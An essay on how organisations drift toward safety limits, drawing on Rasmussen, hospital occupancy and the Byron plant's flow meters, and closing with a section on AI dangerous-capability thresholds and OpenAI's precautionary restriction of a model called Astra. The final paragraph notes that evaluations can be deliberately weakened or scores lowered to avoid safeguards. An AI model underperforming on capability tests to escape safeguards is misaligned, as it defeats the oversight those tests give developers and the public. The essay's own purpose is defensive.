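Nobody at Byron set out to run above the limit. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought that ordinary decisions, each sensible to the person making it, could gradually bring an organisation close to an accident. His 1997 paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* describes work as having three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards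 the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push the other way, but staff feel the pressure of cost and workload every day.

People can't avoid this just by following instructions, because no instructions cover every situation. They try small variations and tend to keep those that save time or money. When nothing goes wrong, the variation becomes normal practice. But years without an accident are weak evidence that the variation is safe. A shortcut with a 2% chance of causing an accident each year has an 82% chance of causing none in ten years.

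The danger is also hard to see because a hazardous system has several defences, and different people look after them. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments planned the harbour, the cargo, the passenger numbers and the timetable, each trying to make their own part more efficient. Together they left the ship so vulnerable that one person's action could set off the accident. Rasmussen saw a similar drift in the court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl.

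His account is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Investigators nearly always find some earlier attempt to save money, but nobody investigates the companies that made the same savings without an accident. The Byron case only partly fits his account. Exelon bought more equipment with money meant for training, and the stations did less testing after installation than the supplier normally did, but the crews kept to the limit their instruments showed. An organisation can therefore drift past a boundary even if everybody on shift follows the rules, so checking their behaviour isn't enough.

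Richard Cook and Rasmussen applied the idea to hospitals in "Going solid" (2005), named after a term for a boiler that has filled with water. Water barely compresses, unlike steam, so once there is no steam left, a small disturbance causes a large jump in pressure. In a full hospital, a problem in one department likewise spreads quickly to others. A surgeon can't begin an operation because intensive care has no bed, and intensive care can't move a patient out because a ward is waiting for somebody to go home. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, a study of how patients move between care settings, reports that nurses often have to work at the edge of acceptable performance and be flexible with the rules.

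Hospitals run out of beds sooner than their average occupancy suggests. Suppose patients arrive at a 400-bed hospital independently of one another, so that the number who need a bed has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average. At an average occupancy of 87%, or 348 patients, more than 400 need a bed on about 0.3% of days, roughly one day a year. At 95%, or 380 patients, this happens on about 15% of days, or once a week. Epidemics bring many patients at once, so the real risk is probably higher in both cases. A manager who looked only at the average would see that 32 more patients had beds, but not that shortages had become more frequent.

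### What an unused margin costs

Those 32 patients are a real benefit, and an unused margin can also cost money. Sensia claims that a 1.7% increase is worth over $7 million a year to a typical 1,000-megawatt plant. To earn that, the plant would have to produce the extra 17 megawatts all year and sell the power for about $47 per megawatt-hour. That is plausible, though Sensia has an interest in a high estimate.

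One way to choose the size of a reserve is to compare the harm of holding it with the harm of running out. Suppose a hospital judges that turning away a patient in a crisis is ten times as bad as making an ordinary patient wait overnight. Another spare bed is worth holding if the chance of needing it is above one in ten. If a ward needs at least one spare bed on 40% of nights, at least two on 15% and at least three on 4%, it should hold two. The factor of ten is as much a moral judgment as a medical one, so the hospital should make it openly rather than leave it to the nurse on duty.

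A limit that is too cautious can also lead staff to take it less seriously. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team* warns that overregulation leads to more safety violations, because tight standards restrict what staff can do. A crew who have often exceeded an unnecessarily low limit without trouble may pay less attention to a limit that matters.

### Keeping people willing to report the next margin

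If the grid company requires 120 megawatts every day as soon as the plant's owner admits to that figure, the owner will probably hide the next margin, as a nurse hides a bed to protect patients or a factory manager guards against the ratchet effect. That also creates a safety problem, because the grid company no longer knows how much margin it has.

The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on a reserve before anyone measures. For example, they could agree to hold back half of any newly found capacity, so that if the declared figure rises from 100 to 120 megawatts, the plant's daily obligation rises to 110 and the other 10 are kept for emergencies. They also need to agree on who may release the reserve and how soon it must be restored, because a reserve that managers use routinely becomes ordinary capacity. The main weakness is that managers now know about the extra capacity and may break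 the agreement. If they do so in the first difficult winter, people will have more reason to hide capacity than before.

Another remedy is to wait before changing the limit. This lets the people who revealed the capacity benefit from it for a while and gives others time to check the figure. But people can easily waste that time. Byron started using its meters 11 months after Braidwood because of the unexplained difference between them, yet it did no substantial work on the problem in the second half of 1999. The wait should end when a different kind of instrument has confirmed the result, rather than on a fixed date. It should apply only to increases, so if new evidence suggests that the limit is too high, the operator should lower it at once.

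An organisation can also separate the people who measure capacity from those who set targets. At Byron, a supervisor recommended an independent review in January 2002, but the job went back to the engineer who had reported the problem. The meters' supplier also helped review its own product. An independent team using a tracer might have settled the matter years earlier. Separation does less to encourage honesty, though, if the team's figure automatically becomes next year's target.

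The agreed reserve probably protects honest reporting best, because it guarantees that people keep some of the extra capacity they reveal. Independent measurement improves accuracy more. A delay on its own is the weakest of these remedies, but it does little harm when nobody urgently needs the extra capacity.

### When the low figure is the dangerous one

A power plant's engineers subtract an allowance from the measured limit. For a dangerous capability in an AI model, the cautious estimate is the higher one, so the developer should add the allowance to the measured score and apply safeguards when

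measured score + allowance ≥ threshold

Suppose a developer must add stricter safeguards once a model scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 45 out of 100. Chance could move the result by about 10 points either way. If ten times as many tokens would add 13 points, the model might reach 68% with both added, so the developer should treat it as having crossed the threshold.

As with the flow meters, better measurement can reduce the allowance. If the developer tests the model on 400 tasks with the larger budget and gets 50%, the uncertainty from chance falls to about 5 points and the extra 13 points no longer apply. That leaves 5 points for what no test can cover, such as a prompting method invented next year. If 5 points seem too few, the safeguards should stay.

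OpenAI restricted work on its model GPT-6 Astra before it had proof that the restrictions were needed. On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the most serious in its safety framework. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Had it waited for the designation, that work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days. Byron, by contrast, raised its power again because the evidence of a fault was inconclusive.

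The precaution was justified in this case, but "cannot rule out" is a vague standard, because nobody can rule out even a one-in-a-million chance. A developer could state the probability at which it will act, based on the losses that acting and not acting would cause. If an unprotected model would cause 50 times as much loss as the safeguards, the safeguards are worth applying once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 2%. The loss from the safeguards includes the loss to people who would have used the model to find and repair flaws in their own networks. OpenAI also measured its own model and decided what followed from the result, without separating the two jobs.

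Applying safeguards before anyone proves that a model has crossed the threshold can also improve the testing. If safeguards begin only after such proof, a developer can avoid them by testing too poorly to detect the capability. A developer that must rule the capability out before removing safeguards has a reason to pay for more tokens and a better harness. It could still lower the score on purpose, so outside testers should repeat any test that would remove a safeguard.
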